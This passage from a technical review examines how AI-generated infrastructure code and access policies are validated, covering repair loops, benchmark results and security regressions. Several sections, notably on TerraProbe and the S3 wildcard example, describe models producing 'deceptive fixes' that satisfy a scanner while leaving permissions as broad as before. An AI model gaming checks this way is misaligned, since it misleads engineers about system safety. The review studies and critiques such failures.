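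*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that breaks each sentence into parts, such as the person, the action, the resource and any condition. A model writes Rego from these parts, and the system compiles and tests it. Of 389 policies, 371 compiled. Of those, 82.2% passed their positive tests, which are access requests the policy should allow, and 98.9% passed their negative tests, which are requests it should refuse.

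The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the generated policies refuse access by default and a policy that never let anybody in would pass every negative test. The positive figure depends heavily on how the tests are produced, and fell to 62.1% when they came from fixed rules instead of a model. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most of the positive failures on the tests. That's plausible, but it means the pass rate measures the quality of the policies and the tests together.

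Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's follow-up, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), compared a newer system with a single prompt to the same Claude model. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, satisfied a linter and passed both kinds of test. The system produced correct policies for 50.3% of 372 sentences, and the single prompt for 15.3%. Much of the gap arose because the single prompt produced Rego for only 77 sentences. On those 77, the system scored 90.9% and the single prompt 74.0%.

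Some of the single prompt's policies compiled but didn't match the meaning of the original sentence. In five of eight cases where the sentence prohibited something, the policy refused access by default but had no working deny rule, so nothing would override another rule that granted access. For three of five sentences about people's own records, the policy omitted the ownership condition, so anyone with the right role could read everyone's records. These counts are small. The newer system looks for phrases such as "their own" in the original sentence and sends the policy back to the model if the matching condition is missing, but this check covers only the kinds of phrases its designers anticipated.

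The newer system also adjusts its tests to fit the policy. Before running a positive test, it reads the conditions in the generated rule and adds any missing fields to the test's input. If the model had added a condition that the user didn't ask for, the adjusted test could supply the required field and still pass. According to the paper, its measure of correctness doesn't establish that a policy fully matches the original intent.

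### A second model and a translation back

One model can write a policy and another can write its tests. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated policies from the code, comments and documentation of 228 public software projects. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the policies, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 wrote the tests. After repairs, 99% to 100% of the Rego policies were valid, but they gave the expected answer in only 76.3% to 80.2% of tests, depending on the pair of models.

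Two people reviewed a sample of the tests and judged 91.5% of the Rego ones correct, so faulty tests probably explain less than half of the disagreement. The rest presumably comes from faulty policies that the validator accepted.

Agreement between a policy and a test is weaker evidence. Reparo rechecks a test when the policy gives a different answer, so an error shared by both would not prompt a recheck. Mostofa and colleagues warn that shared errors are possible because both models worked from the same material. For example, a mistake in a project's documentation could mislead both.

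Back-translation instead compares a rule with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system that does this for policies represented as a graph, not for Rego. The system uses a fixed template to turn each extracted rule into a plain English sentence. A language model then judges whether the two sentences mean the same thing, and the system sends mismatches to a person.

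One test used 120 rules with deliberate errors, such as allowing access to a patient's whole record when the original sentence allowed access only to an identifier. Tests of the graph's structure caught 11, and back-translation caught 109. On the system's real output, back-translation and a few simple automatic checks flagged 75 of 714 sentences, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. Three of the five missed errors were rules that had lost a condition but otherwise stayed close to the original wording.

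The judge in that test, Qwen3.8-27B, was the same model that had extracted the rules. A weaker judge from another family, gpt-oss-20b, did no better alone on this task. It found 24 of the 31 errors, including one that Qwen3.8-27B had missed, so the two together found 27.

### When one model writes both the configuration and the rule

Suppose the shop's engineer had asked only for encryption, and the agent wrote both the configuration and a rule to check it. Like the unit test in the last section, the rule would probably look only for the encryption argument. It would compile and pass a positive and a negative test, and its back-translation would match the engineer's request for an encrypted database. None of these checks would show that the rule does not cover the existing orders.

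The rule and the configuration both express the agent's first interpretation, so a passing rule doesn't give a reviewer a second opinion. A different model might catch a dropped condition or a wrong argument, but it's less likely to supply something the engineer never wrote, because it receives the same sentence. Using human authors doesn't fully solve the problem either, as the 117 corrected specifications in IaC-Eval show.

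The shop's general rule against deleting databases would have stopped this plan. Someone wrote that rule before the user made the request, to prevent data loss, and the agent had no part in writing it.

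## How much does feeding validator errors back to the model help?

The shop's rule stops the plan and returns the message `aws_db_instance.orders: this plan deletes a database`. That message can go to the engineer, or it can go straight back to the agent for another try, in what is called a repair loop. In published experiments, repair loops raise success rates considerably, mainly by removing errors that a validator can identify. They do little to meet requirements that no check in the loop covers.

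### The loop, step by step

Most repair loops follow roughly this algorithm:

```python
def repair_loop(request, checks, budget):
    history = [request]
    for attempt in range(budget):
        config = model(history)
        failure = first_failure(checks, config)
        if failure is None:
            return config
        history += [config, failure.message]
    return None
```

The model writes a configuration, and `first_failure` runs the checks in order, such as schema validation, the plan and the policy rules. It stops at the first check that fails, because a configuration that Terraform can't parse has no plan for the policy rules to check. The loop then adds the configuration and the error message to the history, and the model tries again. The loop returns the configuration once every check passes. If the budget runs out first, a person has to take over.

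One cycle can be very short. Palavalli and Santolucito (2024), in *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*, give this example of an error from cfn-lint, the CloudFormation linter:

```
E1015 {'Fn::GetAZs': ''} is not of type 'string'
```

A template could cause it by setting a subnet's location like this:

```json
"AvailabilityZone": {"Fn::GetAZs": ""}
```

`Fn::GetAZs` returns a list of the availability zones (separate groups of data centres) in a region, but a subnet belongs to only one. A model that receives the message can revise the line to pick the first item:

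```json
"AvailabilityZone": {"Fn::Select": [0, {"Fn::GetAZs": ""}]}
```

cfn-lint accepts this, and the loop goes on to the next check. The message identified the faulty expression and the expected type. It didn't mention `Fn::Select`, so the model had to know that already.

### Real deployment as the last check

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes IaCGen, a repair loop for CloudFormation. IaCGen checks the file's format with yamllint, checks the template with cfn-lint, and then creates the resources in an isolated AWS account, which it empties afterwards. The researchers tested six models on 153 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model deployed successfully within a given number of attempts, including the first answer.

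| Attempts allowed | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2 | 26.8 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 64.9 | 66.7 | 39.0 | 53.6 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| 10 | 91.6 | 86.9 | 66.2 | 68.0 | 56.9 | 54.6 |
| 15 | 95.5 | 92.8 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 61.4 | 55.2 |

Every model at least doubled its success rate within ten attempts, but GPT-4o then stopped improving at about 55%. The paper's abstract reports higher success rates of more than 90% for every model within 25 attempts, and 98% for the two Claude models. Those runs also included feedback from people.

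After each of the first two failures at a stage, IaCGen shows the model only which stage failed, for example that the template contains YAML syntax errors. After later failures it provides the complete error message, up to four times per stage. Depending on the model, the brief feedback was enough for 4.6% to 17.6% of the tasks, while another 28.1% to 51.0% needed the complete message.

Models used some of their attempts on matters of style. o3-mini kept putting spaces inside brackets, which YAML allows but yamllint's rules forbid. Several models used a text-substitution function with nothing to substitute, which cfn-lint flags. These two faults made up about 6% of all errors, and neither would have stopped a deployment.

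Keeping the whole history of earlier templates and errors also helps. Zhang and colleagues compared IaCGen with a version in which Claude 3.5 received only the original request, the latest template and its error. The two did about equally well for the first two attempts, but IaCGen did better after that. It needed 4.55 attempts on average to produce a deployable template, compared with 5.41 for the version without the full history. Without that history, models working on a new error often reintroduced one they had already fixed.

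The loop was cheap. Model use and AWS charges together came to between $0.08 and $0.46 per deployable template, depending on the model.

A deployable template could still be wrong. In a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the templates fully matched the user's intent. The researchers judged this by comparing resources and arguments with a reference template, so some failures may be reasonable alternative designs. The templates passed 75.3% of Checkov's security policies, but only 8.4% of templates passed all of them. That is a strict standard because Checkov has many minor rules.

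IaCGen's feedback loop ended once AWS had created the resources. It never returned the intent or security results to the model, so these figures don't measure how well a model can repair such faults.

The isolated account also starts each test empty, so the shop's edit would have deployed there on the first attempt, with encryption on and no orders to lose. Running the same loop against the production account would be reckless, because an attempt can change something before it fails.

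### Why policy failures can rise when repair works

Jouini tested a repair loop with GPT-4o that ended by checking each task's answer against an OPA policy instead of deploying it. The table compares the model's first answers on the 186 tasks with the results after up to three retries. The model had access to provider documentation when it wrote the first answers.

| Result | First answer | After retries |
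|---|---|---|
| Passed everything | 131 (70.4%) | 157 (84.4%) |
| Failed schema validation | 27 | 8 |
| Failed at the plan | 19 | 7 |
| Failed the policy | 9 | 14 |

Policy failures rose by more than half even though the loop was working well, because a configuration is checked against the policy only after it passes validation. Once the model repairs a validation error, the configuration is checked against the policy for the first time and may fail. Jouini calls this "failure promotion".

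The totals fit that explanation. Before the retries, 140 configurations reached the policy check and 131 (93.6%) passed. Afterwards, 171 reached it and 157 (91.8%) passed, so the pass rate fell only slightly. The totals don't rule out that a few repairs also broke configurations that had previously met their policies.

A team that counts policy violations could easily misread the effect of a repair loop, because the count may rise even as the share of good changes rises. The team can avoid this by counting how many configurations reach each check and how many pass it.

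### The error message or just another try?

A model can also succeed on its second attempt by luck. An experiment needs to compare retries with and without the error message to measure what the message adds. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jouini made this comparison directly. Luck probably played only a small part in their results, because both set the models to give their most likely output each time, so a retry without the message would mostly have repeated the first answer.

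*SWE-InfraBench*, the benchmark of changes to existing CDK projects, allows the comparison for three models. Tarasova and colleagues ran some models several times from scratch. In separate runs, they gave models a second attempt along with error output. The brief output listed basic errors and the number of tests passed, while the full output included diagnostic details for every test. The table gives the percentage of the 100 tasks solved.

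| Model | One attempt | Either of two fresh attempts | Retry with brief errors | Retry with full errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 36 | 44 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 38 | 41 | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24 | 33 | 40 | 43 |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fresh attempt added only 2 points, while a retry with the full errors added 30, so the messages clearly helped. Some of that gain, however, came from expected values that the tests revealed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a fresh attempt would have produced most of the gain seen with feedback. With five fresh attempts, it solved 47% of the tasks, more than with one retry using the errors, though at greater cost.

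So how much an error message helps depends a good deal on the model. With some models, generating several configurations and keeping one that passes might work as well as feeding errors back.

### Why most of the gain comes early

The earliest of these experiments, by Palavalli and Santolucito, found diminishing returns. They had GPT-4o write five CloudFormation templates for each of 33 descriptions, 165 in all, and sent each template back ten times with its cfn-lint errors. They repeated the whole procedure six times. The total number of errors and warnings fell steeply at first and levelled off at about the fifth round. By then, GPT-4o was introducing errors about as fast as it removed them, and one bad repair sometimes created several new ones.

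They measured the total number of errors, not the number of valid templates, so a few very bad files could account for much of the plateau. They also suspected that other models would plateau similarly. But when Zhang and colleagues looked at cfn-lint alone, all of Claude 3.5's templates passed within five attempts. The tasks were different, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that the plateau isn't inherent to the method.

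In Jouini's experiment, the gains came even sooner. About 83% of GPT-4o's tasks passed on the first or second attempt, only about three tasks passed on the third or fourth, and 16% failed all four.

This pattern makes sense because one retry is usually enough when the error message contains the information needed for a fix or prompts the model to use relevant information from its training. Otherwise, the next round tends to produce the same message or a similar one, with little new information to guide the fix. The tasks still failing after two attempts are therefore mostly those where the messages don't help.

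IaCGen seems to be an exception, since its gains continued well past the fifth attempt. Much of the difference probably comes from its vague early feedback. A template with one fault in cfn-lint and another at deployment could use six attempts before the model received both error messages in full. Real deployments also tend to reveal problems one at a time, because AWS can't report a fault in a resource it hasn't tried to create.

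In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) tracked Checkov results across repair rounds for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large on IaC-Eval tasks. The average share of checks passed was 73.2% for first answers, 81.7% after two repairs and 83.1% after three. It then barely changed, at 83.4% after the fourth repair and 82.6% after the fifth. They recommend stopping after three repairs.

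They also point out that earlier studies reported the best result so far, which can't fall even when the latest repair makes things worse. That criticism is fair, but the small dip at the end is weak evidence of harm. Templates left the experiment once they passed every check, so the last average covers only 1,029 runs, compared with 3,151 after the first repair, and the remaining templates were presumably the difficult ones. Some repairs did break checks that had passed before, as the next section discusses. A simple precaution is to save every version and return the best one instead of the latest.

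Two or three retries, each with the validator's complete error messages, are therefore a sensible limit. If the same error comes back, new information from documentation or a person would help more than another attempt.

### What an error message leaves out

When a configuration contains an invented argument, Terraform reports that the argument is not expected there. This identifies the wrong name but may not reveal the right one, because there may be dozens of valid names, and the needed argument may belong in another block or not exist. Terraform suggests an alternative when the wrong name is spelled much like a real one, which helps with typing mistakes, but models rarely make those.

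The smallest model in Jouini's study, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, often got stuck this way. Repair raised its success rate from 45.7% to 62.9%, but invented arguments and similar errors still accounted for 27 of its 69 remaining failures, compared with 2 of 29 for GPT-4o. The larger model could presumably produce the right name more often once the error was pointed out.

Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that models invent such names because they probably learned Terraform from public example code, not from the providers' schemas. Public code contains many custom modules, whose authors choose their own argument names, and those names can look just like real provider arguments. If this explanation is right, a model told that one plausible name is wrong will often just replace it with another plausible name.

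Other errors involve missing information that the model doesn't have. The most common error in IaCGen, at about 15% of the total, came from parameters without values. A typical message was "Parameters: [KeyName] must have values", where `KeyName` is the name of a login key for a server. The model could make up a name, but AWS would then return an error because no such key exists, which was another of the five most common errors. An engineer would supply the name of her own key, but the isolated account had no keys, so the model had to create one in the template or do without.

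Test setups can also produce errors that no reasonable repair would fix. Jouini attributes the 7 plan failures that remained after GPT-4o's retries to tasks involving AWS Lambda, a service that runs uploaded programs. The configurations referred to a program file that was missing from the test environment. The 14 policy failures came from the benchmark's unstated labels and faulty rules. So at least 21 of the 29 remaining failures are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o uses error messages.

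One remedy is to include the fix in the feedback. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) describes a loop that translates each validator error into a specific edit, such as adding a required field or correcting the format of an identifier, and gives priority to small edits that have worked before. This should work well for errors with a standard fix, but somebody has to know that fix in advance, and there is no standard fix for an argument the model invented.

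An organisation can do something similar with its own policy rules, since it writes the messages. The shop's current message reports only that the plan deletes a database. An agent could respond by removing the encryption line, which would satisfy the rule but leave the database unencrypted. A better message would add that encrypting an existing database requires an encrypted copy, link to the shop's procedure, and tell the agent to hand that part to an engineer.

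### Looking up the right answer

Documentation can supply the argument name that an error message leaves out. Jouini compared several ways of giving documentation to Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, all without retries.

| Access to provider documentation | Passed everything | Failed validation | Failed plan | Failed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 144 | 7 | 9 |
| Fetched once, before writing | 32.8% | 98 | 15 | 12 |
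| Tool server, used while writing | 42.5% | 82 | 10 | 15 |
| Text search, used while writing | 45.7% | 66 | 14 | 21 |

The tool server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The text search used a database of documentation that Jouini had divided into short passages. The difference between these two methods was small enough to be due to chance. Both did significantly better than a single fetch in advance, because the model could look things up as it discovered what it needed. Policy failures rose here too, because more configurations got far enough to be tested.

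GPT-4o gained even more from the tool server, which raised its success rate from 41.4% to 70.4% and cut its validation failures from 76 to 27. That 29-point gain is about twice what retries added afterwards. The comparison slightly undersells retries, because documentation had already prevented many of the errors they could have fixed, and Jouini didn't test GPT-4o with retries alone. Still, looking up the schema before writing seems a better use of effort than guessing and then fixing what the validator rejects.

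Tarasova and colleagues found that adding AWS documentation to the second attempt helped some models and hurt others. With brief error messages, it helped four of seven models, made no difference to two and hurt one. With the full test output, it hurt five of the seven. GPT-4.1 dropped from 48% to 26%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 56% to 65%. The search method may partly explain this. The models chose their search terms while writing the first attempt, before they knew what would go wrong, so the pages they received didn't necessarily concern the error. Some models may also have been unable to handle long error output plus several pages of loosely related documentation.

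Validator messages can also improve the instructions a model receives before it starts. In another of Jouini's experiments, GPT-5.4 studied the errors from 80 trial runs and rewrote the standing instructions for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, adding rules such as the permitted length of passwords for one of AWS's cache services. First-attempt success rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. According to Jouini, the new instructions covered constraints that appear in AWS's error messages but not in the provider's documentation. A team could do the same by hand, adding a line to the agent's instructions whenever an error keeps recurring.

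### Evidence on current agents

Most of these figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models make fewer of the errors that repair loops fix best. For example, GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o on Jouini's tasks when neither had documentation or retries. But GPT-4o with documentation and retries beat GPT-5.4 without them, by 84.4% to 62.4%. Jouini didn't test GPT-5.4 with retries.

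The best evidence that feedback loops still help newer models comes from Chauhan's September 2026 study of repairing security findings. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick all wrote syntactically valid Terraform every time, with or without a loop, but the loop produced significantly more verified fixes than single prompts did.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared how well a current frontier coding agent writes infrastructure code with and without validator feedback. Such a comparison would be awkward to set up because these agents normally run commands and read the errors without being told to, so the researcher would have to remove their access to the validators.

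The nearest test is *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 operations tasks, such as recovering a crashed system or repairing a storage array. The tasks did not involve Terraform files. The agents had full control of real or virtual machines and usually 30 minutes per attempt. Average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%, and the most reliable combination completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

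The agents could observe the systems they were repairing but not the tests that would grade them. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because not every task included all three kinds of check, but their order is what one would expect if agents mainly fix what they get feedback on. A broken service returns errors until somebody repairs it, whereas leftover files and unclosed incident records usually produce no errors.

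## Can a repair pass the check and leave the system no safer?

A repair loop stops when its checks pass, but a passing check doesn't prove that the system is safer. A model may respond to a security finding by changing the wrong setting, in which case the next scan will report the finding again. It may produce a deceptive fix, which removes the finding but not the problem. Or it may fix the problem but create another, which is a security regression if a check that used to pass now fails.

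Researchers have measured wrong edits fairly well but regressions only roughly. The main study of deceptive fixes contains errors serious enough to make its rates unreliable for now.

### Changing the wrong setting

In the September 2026 experiment with the unencrypted server disks, Chauhan tested repairs to 70 flawed files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. Each file broke a different Checkov rule. Chauhan tested each of three models with three methods on every file, for a total of 630 runs.

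The plain prompt told the model to fix the security misconfiguration but didn't say what it was. The structured prompt named the rule, the resource and the lines, and asked for the answer as JSON. The repair loop started with the structured prompt and allowed two retries, each prompted with Checkov's output on the failed attempt.

Chauhan's framework, IaC-Guard-V, counts a repair as a verified fix if Checkov can parse the file, the target rule no longer fails anywhere in it, and no other rule has started failing. The table gives the share of verified fixes for the 50 Terraform files.

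| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Kubernetes was easier. Both Claude models fixed all 20 manifests with every method, and Llama 4 Maverick fixed all 20 with the loop.

Sonnet first turned off the server's public address instead of encrypting its disks, then added the encryption on the second attempt in response to Checkov's output. Repeating the check works well for this kind of mistake because Checkov still reports the unfixed problem, and that report can be given back to the model.

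The low scores for single attempts understate the models' ability, because the plain prompt didn't specify which weakness Chauhan had in mind, and a server template can have several.

Oddly, naming the rule lowered the scores. Chauhan suggests that the JSON format caused errors and that the extra detail made the models focus too narrowly on one resource. The scoring probably contributed too, because a model that correctly repaired the resource named in the prompt still failed if another resource in the file broke the same rule. Many of the files, which came from Checkov's own test suite, contain several faulty resources.

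Checkov's output would then have pointed to the other resource. Opus fixed 17 files on the first attempt, 28 more on the second and one on the third. Some of the gain on the second attempt is probably due to the feedback revealing how much of the file the test covered.

Llama 4 Maverick with the loop beat Opus with the plain prompt, and Chauhan concludes from this that verification matters more than the choice of model. But the loop also specified which rule to fix, which the plain prompt did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

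A bigger limitation is that Checkov supplied both the feedback and the score. A fix counts as verified if Checkov no longer flags it. Chauhan ran no plan and had nobody judge whether the repairs served their purpose, which the paper leaves to future work. Deleting the faulty resource could satisfy all three conditions. Using an argument the provider doesn't support could also satisfy them, since the syntax test only requires Checkov to parse the file.

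The shop's edit would also count as a verified fix. Missing encryption had the best results of any category, at 97% across the three models with the loop, because the repair usually requires setting only one argument.

### What a deceptive fix looks like

Permissions offer a simple example. AWS controls access through its Identity and Access Management service (IAM), whose policies list the actions someone may take and the resources they may take them on. Suppose a policy contains this statement about S3, AWS's storage service:

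```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*"}
```

A scanner rule forbids a lone asterisk as the resource, so a model changes the statement to this:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::*"}
```

The new value matches every S3 bucket and every file in it. The policy now passes a rule that looks only for a lone asterisk, but anyone with this policy can still read or delete all the company's stored files. The model may simply have produced an edit that resembles a narrower permission, with no intent to evade the rule.

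IaC-Guard-V can't detect a fix like this because Checkov no longer reports the finding. Someone has to compare the fix with the purpose of the rule.

### How far to trust TerraProbe

In *TerraProbe* (June 2026), Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas tried to measure how often a repair passes the check but leaves the system no safer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one attempt each at repairing 96 Terraform modules. They had planted a single defect in 28 of the modules and taken the other 68 from public GitHub projects. The prompt contained the file, one Checkov finding, and instructions to write a minimal patch that addressed only that finding.

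These are the results for Gemini:

| Test | Repairs that passed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The target finding is gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| Checkov reports no findings at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| `terraform validate` succeeds | 87 (90.6%) |
| Terraform produces a plan | 38 (39.6%) |
| The plan can be compared with the one before the repair | 37 (38.5%) |

The paper emphasizes the drop from 83.3% to 10.4%, but the prompt told the model to change nothing else. If a file had five other findings before the repair, a model that followed instructions would have left all five in place.

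The 39.6% is also a poor measure of the repairs. Many of the public modules couldn't produce a plan before a model edited them, because Terraform couldn't set up their providers in the test environment.

Reviewers then examined the 37 repairs with comparable plans. They judged all 23 repairs of planted defects to be genuine. Of the 14 real-world repairs, they judged 10 deceptive and 3 genuine, and the remaining one had left the finding in place. GPT-4o's fixes were deceptive in 9 of 14 cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 8 of 14. The paper concludes that deceptive fixes are a systemic problem, rather than one specific to a single model, under these conditions.

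Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes concern the Checkov rule `CKV2_AWS_11`. According to the paper, this rule flags IAM policies with a wildcard as the resource, and the model rearranged each policy so that the rule no longer detected the wildcard. But Checkov's index names this rule "Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs". A VPC is a private network on AWS, and flow logs record its traffic. The index lists the wildcard rules as `CKV_AWS_355` and `CKV_AWS_356`.

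Palo Alto Networks, the company behind Checkov, has a similarly numbered rule in its commercial product. The company's *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* rates the rule low severity and lists attaching a flow log resource to the network as the fix.

The tenth case has the same problem. The paper describes `CKV_DIO_2` as a rule about placeholder credentials, while the index says it requires a server at the cloud company DigitalOcean to specify an SSH login key.

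Rearranging an IAM policy can't satisfy a rule about flow logs, so either the paper's rule numbers or its account of the repairs is wrong. If only the numbers are wrong, the ten cases might still be good examples. According to the paper, a replication package will include the models' outputs, so someone could read them to find out which is wrong.

Other details don't fit together either:

- The paper states that every deceptive fix passed all five automated tests. It also reports that nine of Gemini's ten introduced a new Checkov finding, which would have failed the test for no findings.
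- It states that permissions stayed the same or got worse in every case. In one case, though, the repair cut a policy from all IAM actions to read-only ones. The wildcard remained, but the policy no longer allowed anyone to change permissions.
- One table's percentages imply 41 comparable plans for GPT-4o and 45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another gives 37 for each.
- The paper reports that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes and 85.7% of Claude's eight introduced new findings. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases.

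The researchers also ran the test with extra supporting files so that more of the public modules could produce a plan. Reviewers examined 31 of Gemini's repairs from that run and found 28 genuine fixes, 3 that left the finding in place, and no deceptive ones. These repairs appear to be for the modules that the extra files made testable. If so, the deceptive share of the real-world repairs is 10 of 45, or 22%, even if all ten really are deceptive. The abstract gives only the higher rates.

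Deceptive fixes are possible, but their frequency is unknown. Alsaid and colleagues offer three explanations for them. Public code may contain many edits that stop a scanner's warning without fixing the problem, rules often cover less than they are meant to prevent, and the prompt didn't state the rule's purpose. The last explanation is the easiest to test, by adding a sentence about the purpose to the prompt and comparing the results, but the study didn't do this.

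### Counting regressions with two buckets

In their August 2026 study, Agyekum and Santos looked for security regressions in 5,968 repair histories. Each history starts with a model's first answer to an IaC-Eval task and includes up to five repairs. The researchers tracked 30 Checkov rules across versions and counted a regression when a rule passed in one version and failed in the next.

Checkov gives a separate result for each resource, so one rule can both pass and fail in the same file. The study therefore counted regressions in two ways. The inclusive count includes a rule if it passed for at least one resource before the repair and failed for at least one afterwards. The strict count includes a rule only if it had only passes before the repair and only failures afterwards.

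Suppose a configuration has two storage buckets, A and B, and the rule requires encryption. The two counts then give these results:

| Before the repair | After the repair | Inclusive count | Strict count | Did encryption get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | A passes, B fails | Regression | None | Yes |
| Both pass | Both fail | Regression | Regression | Yes |
| A passes, B fails | A passes, B fails | Regression | None | No |
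| A passes, B fails | Both fail | Regression | None | Yes |

The inclusive count is too high because it treats an unchanged mixture as a regression, as in the third row. The strict count is too low because it misses real losses in the first and fourth rows.

The inclusive count found a regression in 823 histories (13.8%), and the strict count found one in 194 (3.3%). Agyekum and Santos defend the lower figure as a conservative estimate, but only to an order of magnitude, because they ran each configuration once.

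Both percentages probably understate the risk for a configuration that goes through repair. The study had only 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions with Checkov results for both, so at least 1,528 of the histories had no such pair and couldn't show a regression. The figures are 24.8% and 5.2% as a share of the pairs. Neither count includes a new resource that breaks a rule that didn't apply to anything in the previous version.

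Whether a model appears to introduce regressions can depend on how they are counted. When given security documentation, Mistral Large had inclusive regression rates of 33% to 41%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had 2% to 5%. By the strict count, neither model had any regressions in those runs. Agyekum and Santos think Mistral tended to rewrite whole blocks and produce more resources per file, which made a rule more likely to both pass and fail in the same file.

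Comparing results resource by resource would avoid most of this ambiguity, and Checkov's output makes that possible. The comparison is harder when a repair renames or merges resources, because someone then has to match the new resources to the old ones.

Chauhan used a different test for regressions, which flagged any rule that failed after a repair but hadn't failed anywhere in the file before. Sonnet's loop cleared the target finding in 38 of the 50 Terraform files, and in four of those it made another rule fail.

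### Why a rising score can hide a regression

Repairs that caused regressions changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. Agyekum and Santos attribute 79% of the inclusive regressions to restructuring, in which the model loses a security setting while adding, removing or renaming resources. A program assigned these causes by comparing versions, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

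A best-so-far score hides regressions because it can't fall, but the ordinary pass rate can hide them too. A repair that fixes violations of three minor rules and breaks an important rule raises the pass rate. Keeping the best-scoring version doesn't guard against this, so a team has to compare the results rule by rule.

In 967 (36.6%) of the 2,639 regressions in the inclusive count, the rule passed again later in the same history, usually in the next round, so stopping a loop at the first regression would sometimes be premature. But in most cases the rule didn't pass again before the history ended, and in 28.5% of all histories at least one rule switched back and forth between passing and failing. The rules that switched most often concerned IAM policies.

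Agyekum and Santos's advice to stop after the third repair makes sense as a limit on effort, but the third repair was also the most likely to cause a regression. By the inclusive count, 29.5% of third repairs caused one, compared with 20.8% of fifth repairs. Stopping after the third repair gives the model no later round to fix a regression, so a team that follows the advice should compare the third version with the earlier ones before accepting it.

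They also suggest telling the model which checks its previous version passed and restricting its edits to the parts that failed. Both ideas seem sensible because many regressions came from large rewrites, but the study tested neither.

### Full rescans and second scanners

The simplest remedy is to run every rule on every file before and after the repair, then compare the results. This catches regressions that checking only the target rule would miss. It doesn't catch a deceptive fix if the rule is too narrow, since running the same rule again gives the same result.

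Full rescans also raise false alarms. In the TerraProbe experiment, 10 of Gemini's 23 genuine repairs of planted defects produced a new finding. For example, a model may correctly repair missing flow logs by adding a log store that keeps records for 30 days. Checkov's rule `CKV_AWS_338` requires log stores to keep them for at least a year, so the repair adds a finding even though the network is better monitored than before.

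Alsaid and colleagues propose flagging any repair that increases the number of findings, and call the false alarms manageable. At the rate they measured, the rule could send more than four in ten good repairs to a person for review. It would also miss a repair that removed two trivial findings and added a serious one. A list of new findings with their severities would be more useful than the total number of findings.

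A rescan also has to confirm that the scanner could read the files. *Compared to What?* (2026), a benchmark of model-written infrastructure code, warns that scanner output can degrade silently when a file doesn't parse. A damaged file may then appear to have fewer problems.

That benchmark scanned 1,196 configurations with Checkov, Trivy and KICS, which come from three different vendors. Its paper argues that agreement among them is stronger evidence than any single set of rules. Chauhan likewise suggests checking repairs with Checkov, KICS and another scanner, Terrascan.

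Choosing a second scanner takes some care. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) notes that Terrascan has been archived since November 2025, so its rules are no longer actively developed. By that paper's count, Terrascan had just over 30 Kubernetes checks, compared with more than 160 in Trivy. Trivy also has a "critical" severity level that Checkov lacks, so a team can't simply apply the same threshold to both.

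A second scanner is most valuable if its output never goes back to the model, because the model then can't write the repair just to pass that scanner's checks. Vargas and colleagues gave models the raw output of both Checkov and Trivy. The models acted on Trivy's specific findings more reliably than on Checkov's broader compliance gaps. Using both scanners as feedback may produce better repairs, but it leaves neither as an independent test.

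Even an independent scanner adds little if it has the same rule, as Checkov and Trivy do for the shop's encryption argument.

### Comparing permissions and plans

For access policies, a team can compare what people and programs could do before and after the repair. Alsaid and colleagues provide a short filter that searches a plan for IAM statements with a wildcard as the resource. They report that it catches nine of their ten deceptive fixes, a figure they derive from their own description of the cases.

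The filter looks for a lone asterisk, so it would miss the S3 example above. It reads only resource types with `aws_iam` and `policy` in their names, which excludes `aws_s3_bucket_policy`. One of the nine cases apparently involves a bucket policy, so the filter may miss even that case. It also treats a missing policy as an empty one, so a policy passes if Terraform can't determine it until apply.

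It would also raise false alarms, because AWS doesn't allow some actions to be limited to particular resources. Checkov's wildcard rules apply only to actions that can be limited this way.

The paper also recommends tools that work out what a policy allows, such as AWS's IAM Access Analyzer. Such a tool could detect that the two S3 statements give nearly the same access, but it would need every relevant policy, including any that another team keeps elsewhere. It also covers only permissions, so it would report nothing about the shop's database.

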